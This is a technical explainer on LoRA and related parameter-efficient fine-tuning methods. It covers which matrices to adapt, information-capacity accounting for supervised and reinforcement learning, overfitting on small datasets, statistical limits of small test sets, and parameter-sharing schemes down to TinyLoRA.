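Hu and colleagues recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later users did the same. Thinking Machines Lab found that this worked worse than adapting the MLP matrices. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA learned more slowly on the attention matrices at rank 256 than on the MLP matrices at rank 128, although the two setups had similar numbers of trainable parameters (about 0.25 billion and 0.24 billion). Adapting both kinds of matrix was no better than adapting the MLP matrices alone. The lab saw the same pattern in the mixture-of-experts model, on a small reasoning dataset and in reinforcement learning.

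"LoRA Without Regret" suggests a reason why LoRA does worse when it leaves out the MLP matrices, which applies to the start of fine-tuning. A training step on one token changes the prediction of another by an amount that depends on the dot product of the two tokens' gradients. This dot product is a sum over all trainable parameters, so the modules with the most parameters usually contribute most of it, and in these models those are the MLP modules. LoRA on every matrix approximately preserves these dot products, so its first steps resemble those of full fine-tuning. Leaving out the MLP matrices removes most of the sum.

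Tan and colleagues also measured storage with random tokens, which contain no language to learn, and found a wider gap between MLP and attention updates on Qwen2.5-0.5B than on their small model. On Qwen, the LoRA update to the MLP matrices stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while one of nearly the same size on the attention matrices stored 0.53. They attribute this to the MLP update changing the vector at a position directly, while the attention update acts through averages over earlier positions. Part of the gap may still come from tuning, since the attention update stored nothing at three times the learning rate.

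*Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) trained LoRA to remember documents and also found that attention-only updates were consistently weakest, while updating only the MLP matrices worked about as well as updating all matrices. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) tested two hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with other ways of moving information between positions. In these models, however, attention-only LoRA had the highest or nearly the highest average accuracy, with the fewest trainable parameters. The advice to adapt the MLP matrices is therefore well supported for standard language models, but it may not apply to other designs.

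### A replication and a counterexample

mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated the supervised experiments on Qwen3-4B with 6,400 examples. LoRA matched full fine-tuning there too, again with a best learning rate about ten times higher, and the best rate was lower at low ranks.

*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports a very different result. It trained Qwen3-8B on conversations in which an assistant follows a multi-step procedure, such as handling an insurance claim. A second model scored 200 conversations per condition. With 2,700 insurance conversations as training data, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 for completing the task and LoRA at rank 128 scored 2.10. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 reduced the average gap between the two methods across all criteria only from 2.17 to 1.93. On 6,264 customer-support conversations for the video-call program Zoom, the gap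 was smaller but hardly changed with rank, going from 0.90 to 0.84.

The paper's explanation, given in its title, is that learning a procedure requires a high-rank update. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* cites an earlier finding that full fine-tuning produces updates with 10 to 100 times the rank of typical LoRA updates. This doesn't show that high rank is necessary, because a different, low-rank solution may work just as well.

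Limited capacity is also unlikely to have caused the gap. If LoRA adapts every matrix of a model this size, rank 32 provides more than 80 million parameters, or about 30,000 for each insurance conversation. If capacity were the cause, the gap should also have shrunk a good deal when the number of parameters quadrupled. Using a learning rate too close to that of full fine-tuning, or updating only the attention matrices, would produce a gap that persists like this. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026), which trained LoRA to answer questions about a set of documents, found that higher ranks needed a lower learning rate, and that without it a larger update could look as if it had less capacity. A sweep of learning rates on the insurance data would show whether procedures are an exception.

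### Bits per token and bits per episode

Thinking Machines Lab explains its results by comparing the amount of information in the training data with the amount an update can store. For supervised data, it estimates the former from the loss. If the model gives probability p to the correct next token, a compression program can store that token in −log₂ p bits. Adding up these bits over the first pass through the data, while the model is still learning, gives the size of a compressed file from which the whole dataset could be recovered, so memorising the dataset should take no more bits than that. Language-model datasets typically come to about 1 bit per token, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of one half.

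For reinforcement learning, what the model has to find out is the reward function R, which determines which answers earn a reward. An episode is one answer together with its reward. The basic method updates the weights by

$$G = S \cdot \text{Adv}, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

where y is the model's answer and Adv, the advantage, measures how much better its reward was than expected. S can have billions of entries, but it depends only on the current weights and on the answer the model happened to write. It would be the same under any reward function. Everything the update reveals about R must therefore come through the single number Adv. If Adv can take B distinguishable values, then

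$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv} \mid \text{history}) \le \log_2 B$$

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that G reveals about R, and H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to record Adv. For a right-or-wrong reward this is at most 1 bit per episode, however long the answer is. It is less when the result is predictable. If the model is right 10% of the time, each reward carries about 0.47 bits, and if it is never right, there is nothing to learn from. Tan and colleagues came close to this last case with their planted codes. For a code that appeared 64 times in the training set, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers, of which at most 10 were correct.

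The 1-bit limit applies only to what the model learns about the reward, not to the text of the model's own answers, some of which GRPO stored in the addition experiment. The limit may also not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as methods that train the model to predict its surroundings.

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 competition mathematics problems from MATH, with 32 sampled answers per problem. At 1 bit per answer, the run provides at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA on this model has about 3 million parameters by the essay's count, nearly ten times that number even before allowing 2 bits per parameter. Rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on MATH and on the school-level problems of GSM8K. With Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set, LoRA at different ranks and full fine-tuning progressed almost identically. Hugging Face reproduced part of Thinking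 Machines Lab's result with rank-1 LoRA on its own SmolLM3 model. Over 500 steps, the training reward followed the same curve as with full fine-tuning, again with LoRA at ten times the learning rate. Hugging Face published no comparison on new problems.

If the accounting is right, a reward with more information should eventually need a higher rank. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Gernitis, tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with MATH problems. One version rewarded the final answer, one rewarded each reasoning step, and one rewarded each token according to the probability a larger model assigned it. Gernitis trained at five ranks from 1 to 256 and with full fine-tuning, three times each.

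| Reward given for | Rank 1 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer | 55.0% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Each reasoning step (best score during training) | 46.7% | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Each token | 42.7% | 43.0% | 42.0% |

(With a reward for each step, every model later learned to write more and more steps until it no longer gave an answer, so the table shows its best score and not its final one.)

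Gernitis concludes that the result contradicts the accounting, but the experiment was probably too small to test it. The project's estimate of a rank-r update's capacity, about 4rd bits for a model of width d, is for a single square matrix. The experiment adapted every matrix, so even at rank 1 it trained about 1.1 million parameters, enough for about 2.2 million bits. Training used 1,600 sampled answers of at most 1,536 tokens each. Even if every token's reward had carried a full bit, the total would have been at most 2.5 million bits, barely enough to fill the rank-1 update. The scores are also rough, since each comes from 100 test problems. A limit on capacity can't explain why rank 4 reached only 46.7% with the final-answer reward, well below rank 1.

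### A dataset of 1,000 examples

Suppose a supervised dataset has 1,000 examples with answers of 300 tokens each. At 1 bit per token, the answers contain about 300,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, 150,000 parameters could store all of them.

In each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, rank-1 LoRA adds 26,624 trainable parameters for the four attention matrices and 55,296 for the three MLP matrices. The total is 2,621,440, about 17 times the 150,000 that would be enough to memorise the dataset word for word. The essay rounds its figure to 3 million, and its other counts fit only if LoRA also adapts the output matrix, which turns the final vector into token scores. Including that matrix would bring the rank-1 total to about 2.75 million. Ordinary LoRA, even at rank 1, therefore need not prevent a model from memorising such a dataset. Getting below 150,000 parameters at rank 1 would require adapting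 only one of the 32 layers or sharing parameters between matrices.

The same calculation for other ranks shows how large a dataset would have to be before storage became a limit.

| Rank, all seven matrices in every layer | Trainable parameters | Storage at 2 bits each | 300-token answers that would fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 million | 5.2 million bits | about 17,000 |
| 8 | 21 million | 42 million bits | about 140,000 |
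| 32 | 84 million | 168 million bits | about 560,000 |
| 256 | 671 million | 1.3 billion bits | about 4.5 million |
| 512 | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion bits | about 8.9 million |

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* gives a more cautious rule for supervised training, that there should be at least as many LoRA parameters as tokens in the answers. This halves the figures in the last column, so rank 1 would be enough for roughly 8,700 answers. Under either rule, datasets of a few hundred or a few thousand examples are far below the limit at any rank.

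### How well the accounting holds up

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) arrived at the figure of 2 bits per parameter by training whole networks from scratch on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and place of work, drawn at random from fixed lists, so the researchers knew exactly how much information there was to learn. The figure holds only with 1,000 exposures per fact, and other text in the training data could reduce it drastically. With seven parts of useless text to one part of biographies, and 100 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 20 times less of the useful information. Fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes over its data, and it trains a small update to an existing model, so the rate could be quite different.

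The estimate of 1 bit per token is also too high for many purposes. In the biographies, the facts about one person, apart from the name, take six sentences to state but come to only about 47 bits, calculated from the lengths of the lists. The rest of the text is wording. Thinking Machines Lab makes a similar point about its own estimate, which measures the capacity needed to memorise a dataset perfectly. A model needs less than that to do better on new examples. It can therefore learn its task from a dataset that exceeds the update's capacity on paper, though how much capacity useful learning requires is still an open question.

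Baseten (2025), a company that sells model hosting, reports results at a dataset size where the limit should begin to matter. It trained models to write clinical notes of about 1,000 tokens each from consultations. At 30,000 examples, rank 8 and above still matched full fine-tuning, while ranks 1 and 4 did worse. At 1 bit per token, the notes would contain about 30 million bits. On a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, rank 4 could store about 21 million bits and rank 8 about 42 million, so the estimates also put the required rank between 4 and 8. Both estimates are rough and the close match is partly luck, but the order of magnitude seems right. *Data Quality over Capacity* reports that the required rank roughly doubled each time the number of documents doubled, as these estimates would predict, although this comes from single runs on at most 99 documents.

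Tan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that rank-1 LoRA can memorise a small dataset. They applied it to every layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which gave 550,000 trainable parameters, and trained it on sequences of 64 random tokens. It stored 98% of the information in 800 sequences and 93% in 1,600. The 800 sequences alone hold about 563,000 bits, nearly twice as much as the 1,000 examples in the calculation above, and the model has about a sixteenth as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B. With 3,200 sequences the share fell to 54%, or 2.2 bits per parameter, so the 2-bit figure holds up reasonably well for LoRA if training is long enough. However, these runs were very long, and even the shortest they report, 2,000 steps, went through the 800 sequences 160 times.

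A model stores less when training is shorter, but it can still store specific facts. In a supervised experiment with planted secrets, Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 update for three passes over 2,000 examples. The model stored an average of 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a two-digit code that appeared in four examples, and that it therefore saw 12 times. Of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number, it stored 4.5 when the number appeared in one example, 18.9 when it appeared in four and 23.8 when it appeared in 16. So a customer number that occurs once in a small dataset may be fairly safe after three passes, but one that recurs in several records probably isn't.

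Training fewer parameters may slow memorisation long before it prevents it. In *Memorization for Good* (2023), GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, memorised random orderings of bytes perfectly with only 1,000 trainable parameters in a random subspace, though this could take almost 1,000 passes. Memorising messages of 3,000 tokens took 1,673 passes with 10,000 parameters and 184 with 100,000.

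## Overfitting on a few hundred examples

An update that can memorise a small dataset doesn't always do worse on new examples. To find out whether training fewer parameters helps, researchers have to train updates of several sizes on the same data and test them on held-out examples. Smaller updates did better in some of these comparisons, but in most of those a badly matched learning rate could explain the result equally well.

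### 450 simulated airflows

Engineers who design wings have little data because simulating each example takes a lot of computing time. In *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design*, Yang, Gholami and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on almost 29,000 simulated airflows over simplified wings. They then fine-tuned it on more detailed variants of a NASA reference wing. Generating about 450 samples from 58 wing shapes took 30.4 hours on 160 processors. They used 10-fold cross-validation, running the training ten times with a different tenth of the data set aside for testing each time, and averaged the errors.

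The surface-flow error in the table is the average error in pressure and two components of friction, each as a percentage of its range.

| What training may change | Trainable parameters | Surface-flow error | Error in lift coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 14.52 million (100%) | 0.362% | 0.00406 |
| Attention matrices | 2.19 million (15.0%) | 0.384% | 0.00398 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.24 million (1.7%) | 0.418% | 0.00414 |
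| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.06 million (0.4%) | 0.473% | 0.00450 |

Full fine-tuning predicted the surface flow best. Training only the attention matrices made the error 6.1% larger, and rank-4 LoRA made it about 31% larger. Attention-only training predicted lift slightly better, but overall there is little sign that 14.5 million trainable parameters were too many for 450 samples.

Each of these samples contains many labels, though, because the model predicts three quantities at 32,768 points on the wing. A single airflow therefore supplies almost 100,000 numbers to learn from, even if neighbouring points are highly correlated. In the pretraining stage, Yang and colleagues compared two networks of about a million parameters each. One predicted lift and drag directly, and its lift error was seven times as large on test wings as on training wings. The other predicted the flow at every point, and the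 lift calculated from those predictions had an error only 1.6 times as large on test wings as on training wings. So networks of similar size can overfit by very different amounts.

They also varied the fine-tuning set from 29 samples to about 2,160. With tens of samples, up to about 100, attention-only training beat full fine-tuning, which they attribute to a lower risk of overfitting. But the attention-only runs used a learning rate ten times higher. The number of steps also grew in proportion to the dataset, so if 450 samples got 5,600 steps, 29 samples got only about 360. Full fine-tuning may not have had enough steps to learn at its lower learning rate. At 450 samples, more steps still reduced the test error, whereas overfitting would have increased it. Running full fine-tuning on 29 samples with more steps, or a higher learning rate, would help show whether overfitting was the cause.

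### 500 sentences

In *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, Arunan J (2026) trained two small language models on 500 examples at eight LoRA ranks, with seven random seeds each. SST-2 is the task of classifying whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and MRPC is the paraphrase task on which RoBERTa-Large needed about 200 parameters. The table shows the average held-out loss at five of the ranks.

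| LoRA rank | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, MRPC | RoBERTa-Base, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.403 | 0.601 | 0.440 |
| 8 | 0.385 | 0.584 | 0.326 |
| 32 | 0.400 | 0.574 | 0.271 |
| 64 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.319 |
| 128 | 0.519 | 0.637 | 0.642 |

The loss is lowest at a middle rank in every column, and Arunan J has a theory that predicts this. Suppose the best possible update to a matrix of width d has rank r\*. An update of lower rank r misses some of its directions and pays a fixed price for each one. An update of higher rank can represent the best update exactly, but it also uses its spare directions to fit noise in the n training examples. The excess loss is then roughly

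$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i^2 \;\;\text{for } r<r^*, \qquad c\,\frac{rd}{n} \;\;\text{for } r\ge r^*$$

where σ_i is the strength of the i-th direction of the best update and c is a constant. In a simulated linear problem with d = 64, n = 2,000 and r\* = 4, the excess loss rose from 0.334 at rank 4 to 1.831 at rank 32. With a penalty on the total strength of all directions, it was 0.265 at both ranks. Extra rank can therefore do real harm when training fits the data as closely as possible, but a penalty can remove that harm without reducing the rank.

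The results on the two language models fit the theory less well. The formula implies that excess loss grows in proportion to rank, but DistilBERT's loss on SST-2 hardly changed up to rank 64 and then jumped. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.0% at rank 32 to 64.8% at rank 128, on a task where guessing gets about half right. An overfitted model usually still gets most new examples right, so a drop this large after about 96 training steps looks more like unstable training than overfitting.

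The learning rate is the likely cause. Arunan J used 0.0005 at every rank and set α equal to r, which cancels the division by r that normally keeps the best learning rate nearly constant. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) also raised α in proportion to rank, but tuned the learning rate at each rank on mathematics problems. With Adam, the best value fell from 0.001 at rank 2 to 0.0001 at rank 128. The best learning rate differs between models, but one that suits rank 8 is probably too high for rank 128.

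The same problem has already misled researchers in another area, subliminal learning, where a model picks up a preference from data that seems unrelated to it, such as number sequences written by a model that was told to love cats. An earlier study found that this happened most at middle ranks. When Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate at each rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the peak disappeared and the effect fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256.

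### More data or more parameters

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, varied dataset size and update size together on translation and summarisation, using models they had pretrained themselves. They fitted the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E$$

where L is the prediction error on new text, X the number of trainable parameters and D the number of fine-tuning examples. A, E and the two exponents are constants fitted for each task, and this α has nothing to do with LoRA's scaling constant. For LoRA, α was between −0.0017 and 0.0044. Raising the rank from 4 to 128 would therefore reduce the part of the error above E by 1.5% at most, and on one task would increase it slightly. Doubling the data would reduce that part by about 2 to 5% with LoRA and 6 to 10% with full fine-tuning. *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds,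 too, that updates with few parameters gain less from extra examples.

From these fits, Zhang and colleagues recommend LoRA or prompt tuning for a few thousand examples, LoRA for somewhat larger datasets, and full fine-tuning for millions. But they measured LoRA on 8,000 to 100,000 examples and full fine-tuning on 100,000 or more. Their advice for small datasets therefore relies on extrapolating the full fine-tuning curve well below the range they tested. The dataset size at which one method overtakes the other also varied widely between tasks.

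Studies with fewer examples have mixed results. On RTE, a small set of inference problems, *BEFT* (2025) trained 0.01% of BERT's parameters and reached accuracy comparable to full fine-tuning but no better. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) cites an experiment with 15,000 examples in which raising the rank from 16 to 32 lowered average accuracy on eight commonsense tests from 81.8% to 80.3%. In *Aplaud* (2026), which adapts models to individual users, lower ranks helped on two datasets and hurt slightly on two others.

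### One training problem

Reinforcement learning can work with even less data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem and allowed all 1.5 billion parameters to change. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave the same result.

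The model sampled 1,024 answers to its one training problem at every step, and almost all of them were correct by step 100. Its average score on six test sets still rose another 3.4 percentage points by step 1,540. After about 1,400 steps, its reasoning on the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in. This severe overfitting hardly affected the test problems, where its answers stayed readable and it still scored 74% on MATH500 at step 1,860.

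The model also memorised an error. The problem's answer key gives a wind speed of 12.8, although the exact value is closer to 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.7 (or 12.70) in 57.8% of samples and 12.8 in 6.3%, but training rewarded only 12.8. Wang and colleagues then trained it on answers that were plainly wrong. With 4, which the model sometimes gave, accuracy on MATH500 reached only 57.0%. With 929725, which it practically never gave, accuracy reached 64.4%. A plausible mistake probably does more damage than an implausible one because the model can be rewarded for repeating it.

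Training with only a bonus for varied answers, and no reward for correct ones, still raised the score to 63.4%, so much of the improvement cannot have come from the problem's solution. Part of the gain came from fixing the format of answers, since the untrained model sometimes repeated a meaningless word and never gave a result. Training on the same problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score much less, from 40.8% to 45.8%. In several comparisons, the researchers also picked the best saved copy of the model separately for each test set, so the scores are somewhat higher than a developer should expect.

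*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology. Since a right-or-wrong reward carries little information, these runs probably made existing abilities easier to use instead of adding new ones. The results don't imply that a single example would be enough for supervised fine-tuning.

### Training time, penalties and dropout

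How much of its capacity an update uses depends on how far training moves it, and a simplified model makes this precise. If the loss is a smooth bowl, ordinary gradient descent fits each direction of the update separately, and after t steps it has covered the share

$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t$$

of the distance to the best fit on the training data. Here η is the learning rate and λ is how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Adding up the shares over all directions gives an effective number of parameters.

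Suppose ten directions matter for the task and have ηλ = 0.1, while the rest contain mostly noise and have ηλ = 0.001. Suppose also that a small update with 100 directions includes those ten.

| Directions in the update | Steps | Effective number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,010 | 30 | 39 |
| 100 | 30 | 12 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 96 |
| 1,010 | 3,000 | 960 |

After 30 steps, both updates have covered 96% of the distance in the ten useful directions. The small update fits less noise than the large one for the same number of steps. But a small update trained for 3,000 steps fits far more noise than a large one stopped after 30, despite having a tenth of the parameters. Real networks don't have smooth, bowl-shaped losses, but small updates to them also overfit when trained too long. In *Aplaud*, accuracy on one user dataset fell from 78.6% after five passes to 76.9% after ten, and on another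 from 65.4% to 64.3%.

The best number of passes also depends on the size of the update. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) found that full fine-tuning overfitted more with more passes, whereas training only the classification head needed more passes to do well. Smaller datasets often needed more passes too. Comparing updates after three passes each therefore favours large updates, while comparing them after ten may favour small ones.

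Early stopping deals with this by testing the model on held-out examples at regular intervals and keeping the copy with the best score, so the choice of score matters. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained models on invented documents and saw the held-out loss fall and then rise within a few passes, as expected from overfitting. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models memorised 200 or 3,200 long worked solutions almost perfectly after 16 passes, and their held-out loss rose substantially. Repeating a small dataset still gave better results than one pass over a larger one, and after a single pass even models trained on 51,200 examples often failed to end their answers. If the goal is correct answers, it makes sense to choose the stopping point by accuracy rather than loss.

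Weight decay shrinks the trainable numbers slightly at each step. In LoRA this pulls the update towards zero, and so the model towards its original state. In full fine-tuning, ordinary weight decay pulls the weights themselves towards zero, so keeping them close to the original model requires penalising their distance from the pretrained values instead. In short runs the usual settings do almost nothing. With the optimiser AdamW, a learning rate of 0.0005 and a decay of 0.01, 100 steps shrink a weight by only 0.05%. Wang and colleagues likewise found hardly any difference on MATH500, where their model scored 71.4% with weight decay and 71.8% without it. Dropout sets a random share of the numbers passing through the network to zero at each training step, so that the update can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

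Restricting an update can also strengthen an unintended preference. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 25,800 number sequences from the cat-loving model named the cat as their favourite animal 87% of the time with rank-1 LoRA and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. With 10,000 sequences, models trained with rank-256 updates barely picked up the preference, but adding a suitable weight penalty made it as strong as with an unpenalised rank-8 update. Training on more unique sequences also strengthened it, but more passes over the same sequences did not have the same effect. The researchers hypothesise that all these restrictions favour simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats is a simple way to fit the data. They chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to an average one. Testing on held-out number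 sequences would not have revealed the preference.

### Choosing the size of an update

A developer with a few hundred examples can't work out the right size from theory, but can find a reasonable one by experiment.

1. Hold out whole sources or topics. If 500 insurance claims come from 20 assessors, all the claims from some assessors should stay out of training. A random split would put each assessor's stock phrases on both sides, and a model that had memorised them would seem to generalise. One held-out part is for making choices (the validation set), and another is for a single final test.
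2. Train several sizes, such as ranks 1, 4, 16 and 64, along with full fine-tuning if memory allows. The original model should be in the comparison too, because fine-tuning may not help at all.
3. Tune the learning rate again for each size, and save copies along the way so that each run can stop at its best point. If the best learning rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the range was too narrow. Lee and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate matters much more than tuning the batch size, so a small fixed batch is a sensible way to save time.
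4. Repeat the best setting at each size with several random seeds, which change the starting numbers and the order of the examples.
5. Choose the smallest update whose validation score is within noise of the best, and run the final test on that one only.

Testing five sizes at five learning rates, with two extra seeds for the best setting at each size, takes 35 runs. This is practical on small datasets. Arunan J's 168 runs on small models took about an hour on Apple hardware, though an eight-billion-parameter model would take much longer. With only about 200 examples, cross-validation makes better use of the data than a single small validation set.

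Training loss can't replace the validation set for choosing the size of the update. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), training loss on 10,000 instructions fell steadily from 1.13 at rank 4 to 0.99 at rank 32, so anyone choosing by training loss would pick the largest update. The validation set covers only the task, so refusals need separate tests.

### How much a small test set can show

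Suppose a model passes 180 of 200 held-out prompts. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of the 90% pass rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2.1 percentage points. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 86 to 94%. Getting the standard error down to one point would take 900 prompts. If two models each pass about 90% of separate sets of 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 3.0 points, so a gap of less than about 6 points may be due to chance.

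Testing both models on the same prompts helps, because prompts that both pass or both fail say nothing about which is better. If one model alone passes b prompts and the other alone passes c, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If 8 of 200 examples are answered correctly only by the first model and 4 only by the second, the accuracy gap is 2 points with a standard error of 1.7 points, so even this comparison can't show which model is better.

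Related prompts contain less information than independent ones. If the 200 prompts cover 20 topics with ten prompts each, and results within a topic have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises from 2.1 to about 3.5 points. Training with more random seeds shows how much training varies, but it doesn't make up for having few prompts.

Picking the update with the best score adds a further error. If eight updates are equally good and the errors in their test scores are independent, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. The error is smaller when all eight are tested on the same prompts, but the highest score still tends to be too high, so the final test needs prompts that weren't used to choose the update.

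If a model refuses all 200 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate on requests of that kind could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

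## Thirteen parameters by sharing and tying

Even rank-1 LoRA can memorise a small dataset, so preventing memorisation by limiting the update's size requires training even fewer numbers. LoRA's minimum size depends on the model's width, because it trains at least one column and one row for each matrix it adapts. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is 8,192 numbers, and ordinary LoRA can reduce the total further only by leaving matrices out. Newer methods train fewer numbers by sharing them between matrices or by fixing most of the update in advance. One of them, TinyLoRA, reached 91% on school-level arithmetic problems by training 13 numbers in a model with 7.6 billion parameters.

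### Sharing the row, the column or both

In LoRA's update BA, A multiplies the input and B maps the result to the output. *ShareLoRA* (Song, Harris and colleagues, 2024) shares A, B, or both across all layers and keeps the shared matrices trainable. For 32 weight matrices at rank 1, one shared A and 32 separate Bs have 135,168 parameters, about half as many as without sharing.

They tested this with RoBERTa-Large on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that includes MRPC. LoRA averaged 88.6 with 0.8 million trainable parameters. Sharing A halved the count and left the average at 88.6, while sharing B lowered the average to 88.0. Sharing both cut the count to about 0.03 million and lowered the average to 87.0. Nearly half of that loss came from CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical. Apparently, the layers can use the same few input directions but benefit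 from having different output directions.

### VeRA

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2023), in *VeRA*, went further and froze both shared matrices at random values. Each adapted matrix gets only two trained vectors, b and d, which scale what passes through:

$$\Delta W = \Lambda_b B \Lambda_d A$$

Λ_b and Λ_d are diagonal matrices with b and d on their diagonals. A turns the input into r numbers, d scales each of these, B maps them to the 4,096 outputs, and b scales each output. Training starts with b at zero, so the model is initially unchanged. The random matrices take no storage, because a computer can regenerate them from the same seed.

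For a square matrix of width 4,096, VeRA trains 4,096 + r parameters. At rank 1 that is 4,097, about half of LoRA's minimum. (Morris and colleagues, who developed TinyLoRA, list VeRA's minimum as twice the width, but that doesn't follow from the formula they give beside it.) Each further rank adds one parameter per matrix, compared with 8,192 in LoRA. VeRA at rank 4,096 therefore has the same number of trainable parameters as LoRA at rank 1, although its update can have full rank.

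On six GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-Large, VeRA with 61,000 parameters and LoRA with 0.8 million both scored 87.8. On RoBERTa-Base, VeRA scored 85.2 and LoRA 86.6, but on three of the six tasks LoRA had the advantage of starting from weights that Hu and colleagues had already fine-tuned on a large inference dataset. On the other three, VeRA averaged 84.0 and LoRA 83.9.

### LoRA-XS

VeRA still trains one number for every output, so its count grows with the width of the model. Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, removed this dependence with the singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ. The decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 parts, ordered by strength. Each part has an input direction (a column of V), an output direction (a column of U) and a strength (the singular value, in Σ). LoRA-XS keeps the r strongest parts, freezes them and trains a small r by r matrix R between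 them:

$$W' = W + U_r \Sigma_r R V_r^\top$$

R sets how the existing directions connect. At rank 1 it is a single number, and a value of 0.05 makes the strongest part of W 5% stronger. At rank 2 it has four numbers, two of which can send input from the first direction to the second output and from the second direction to the first output. R has r² numbers regardless of the width of W, so rank 16 takes 256. Bałazy and colleagues calculate that storing a million customised versions of GPT-3 at rank 16 would take 96 gigabytes, down from 144 terabytes with LoRA.

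Their case for using the singular vectors of W starts from a sound theorem that, among all updates of this form, those built on the top singular vectors of the average gradient can come closest to that gradient. They then argue that W's own singular vectors should be a good substitute for the gradient's, because the pretrained weights are roughly a sum of past gradients and fine-tuning gradients resemble those from pretraining. This second step is weaker, because the gradients average out to almost zero near the end of successful training, so the weights need not resemble that average. In their tests, W's singular vectors clearly beat random directions on CoLA, MRPC and QNLI (a question-answering task), but hardly at all on the film-review task SST-2.

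### Uni-LoRA

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-LoRA*, share individual numbers instead of whole rows, columns or matrices. They put the entries of every A and B into one long list, assign each entry at random to one of d groups, and train one number per group. In symbols,

$$\theta_D = P\theta_d$$

where θ_D is the long list and θ_d contains the trained numbers. Each row of P has a single nonzero entry, 1/√n_j, where n_j is the size of the group. The intrinsic-dimension experiments used a similar equation, but with a dense random table or Fastfood as P, and they produced the weights themselves instead of LoRA's factors.

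The scaling by 1/√n_j makes the projection preserve distances, so a step of a given length in θ_d changes the list of LoRA parameters by the same length. VeRA's projection doesn't preserve distances, and it uses 4,096 trained numbers to control B but only r to control A, which the Uni-LoRA paper argues is wasteful. Uni-LoRA's distance guarantee is limited, though, because the model uses the product BA, and equal steps in A and B can change that product by different amounts. On Gemma-7B, Uni-LoRA trained 0.52 million numbers, 0.26% of LoRA's count, and performed about as well as LoRA.

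### TinyLoRA

TinyLoRA starts from LoRA-XS and replaces the trained matrix R with a mixture of fixed random ones:

$$R = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

Each P_i is a random r by r matrix that never changes, and v is a trained vector of length u. Suppose r = 2, u = 1, v = 0.1 and

$$P_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The strongest part of W then becomes 5% stronger and the second strongest 8% stronger. The two off-diagonal entries add weak connections between them. Training can scale this pattern or flip its sign, but it can't change the proportions.

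Tying then lets several matrices use the same v. Each matrix still has its own random P_i and singular vectors, so the same v changes each one differently. If every matrix shares one v with a single entry, training changes only that number, which moves the whole model along one fixed direction.

| Method | One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 32 such matrices |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 262,144 |
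| ShareLoRA, rank 1, shared A | 8,192 | 135,168 |
| ShareLoRA, rank 1, shared A and B | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| VeRA, rank 1 | 4,097 | 131,104 |
| VeRA, rank 256 | 4,352 | 139,264 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 16 | 256 | 8,192 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Uni-LoRA | any number | any number |
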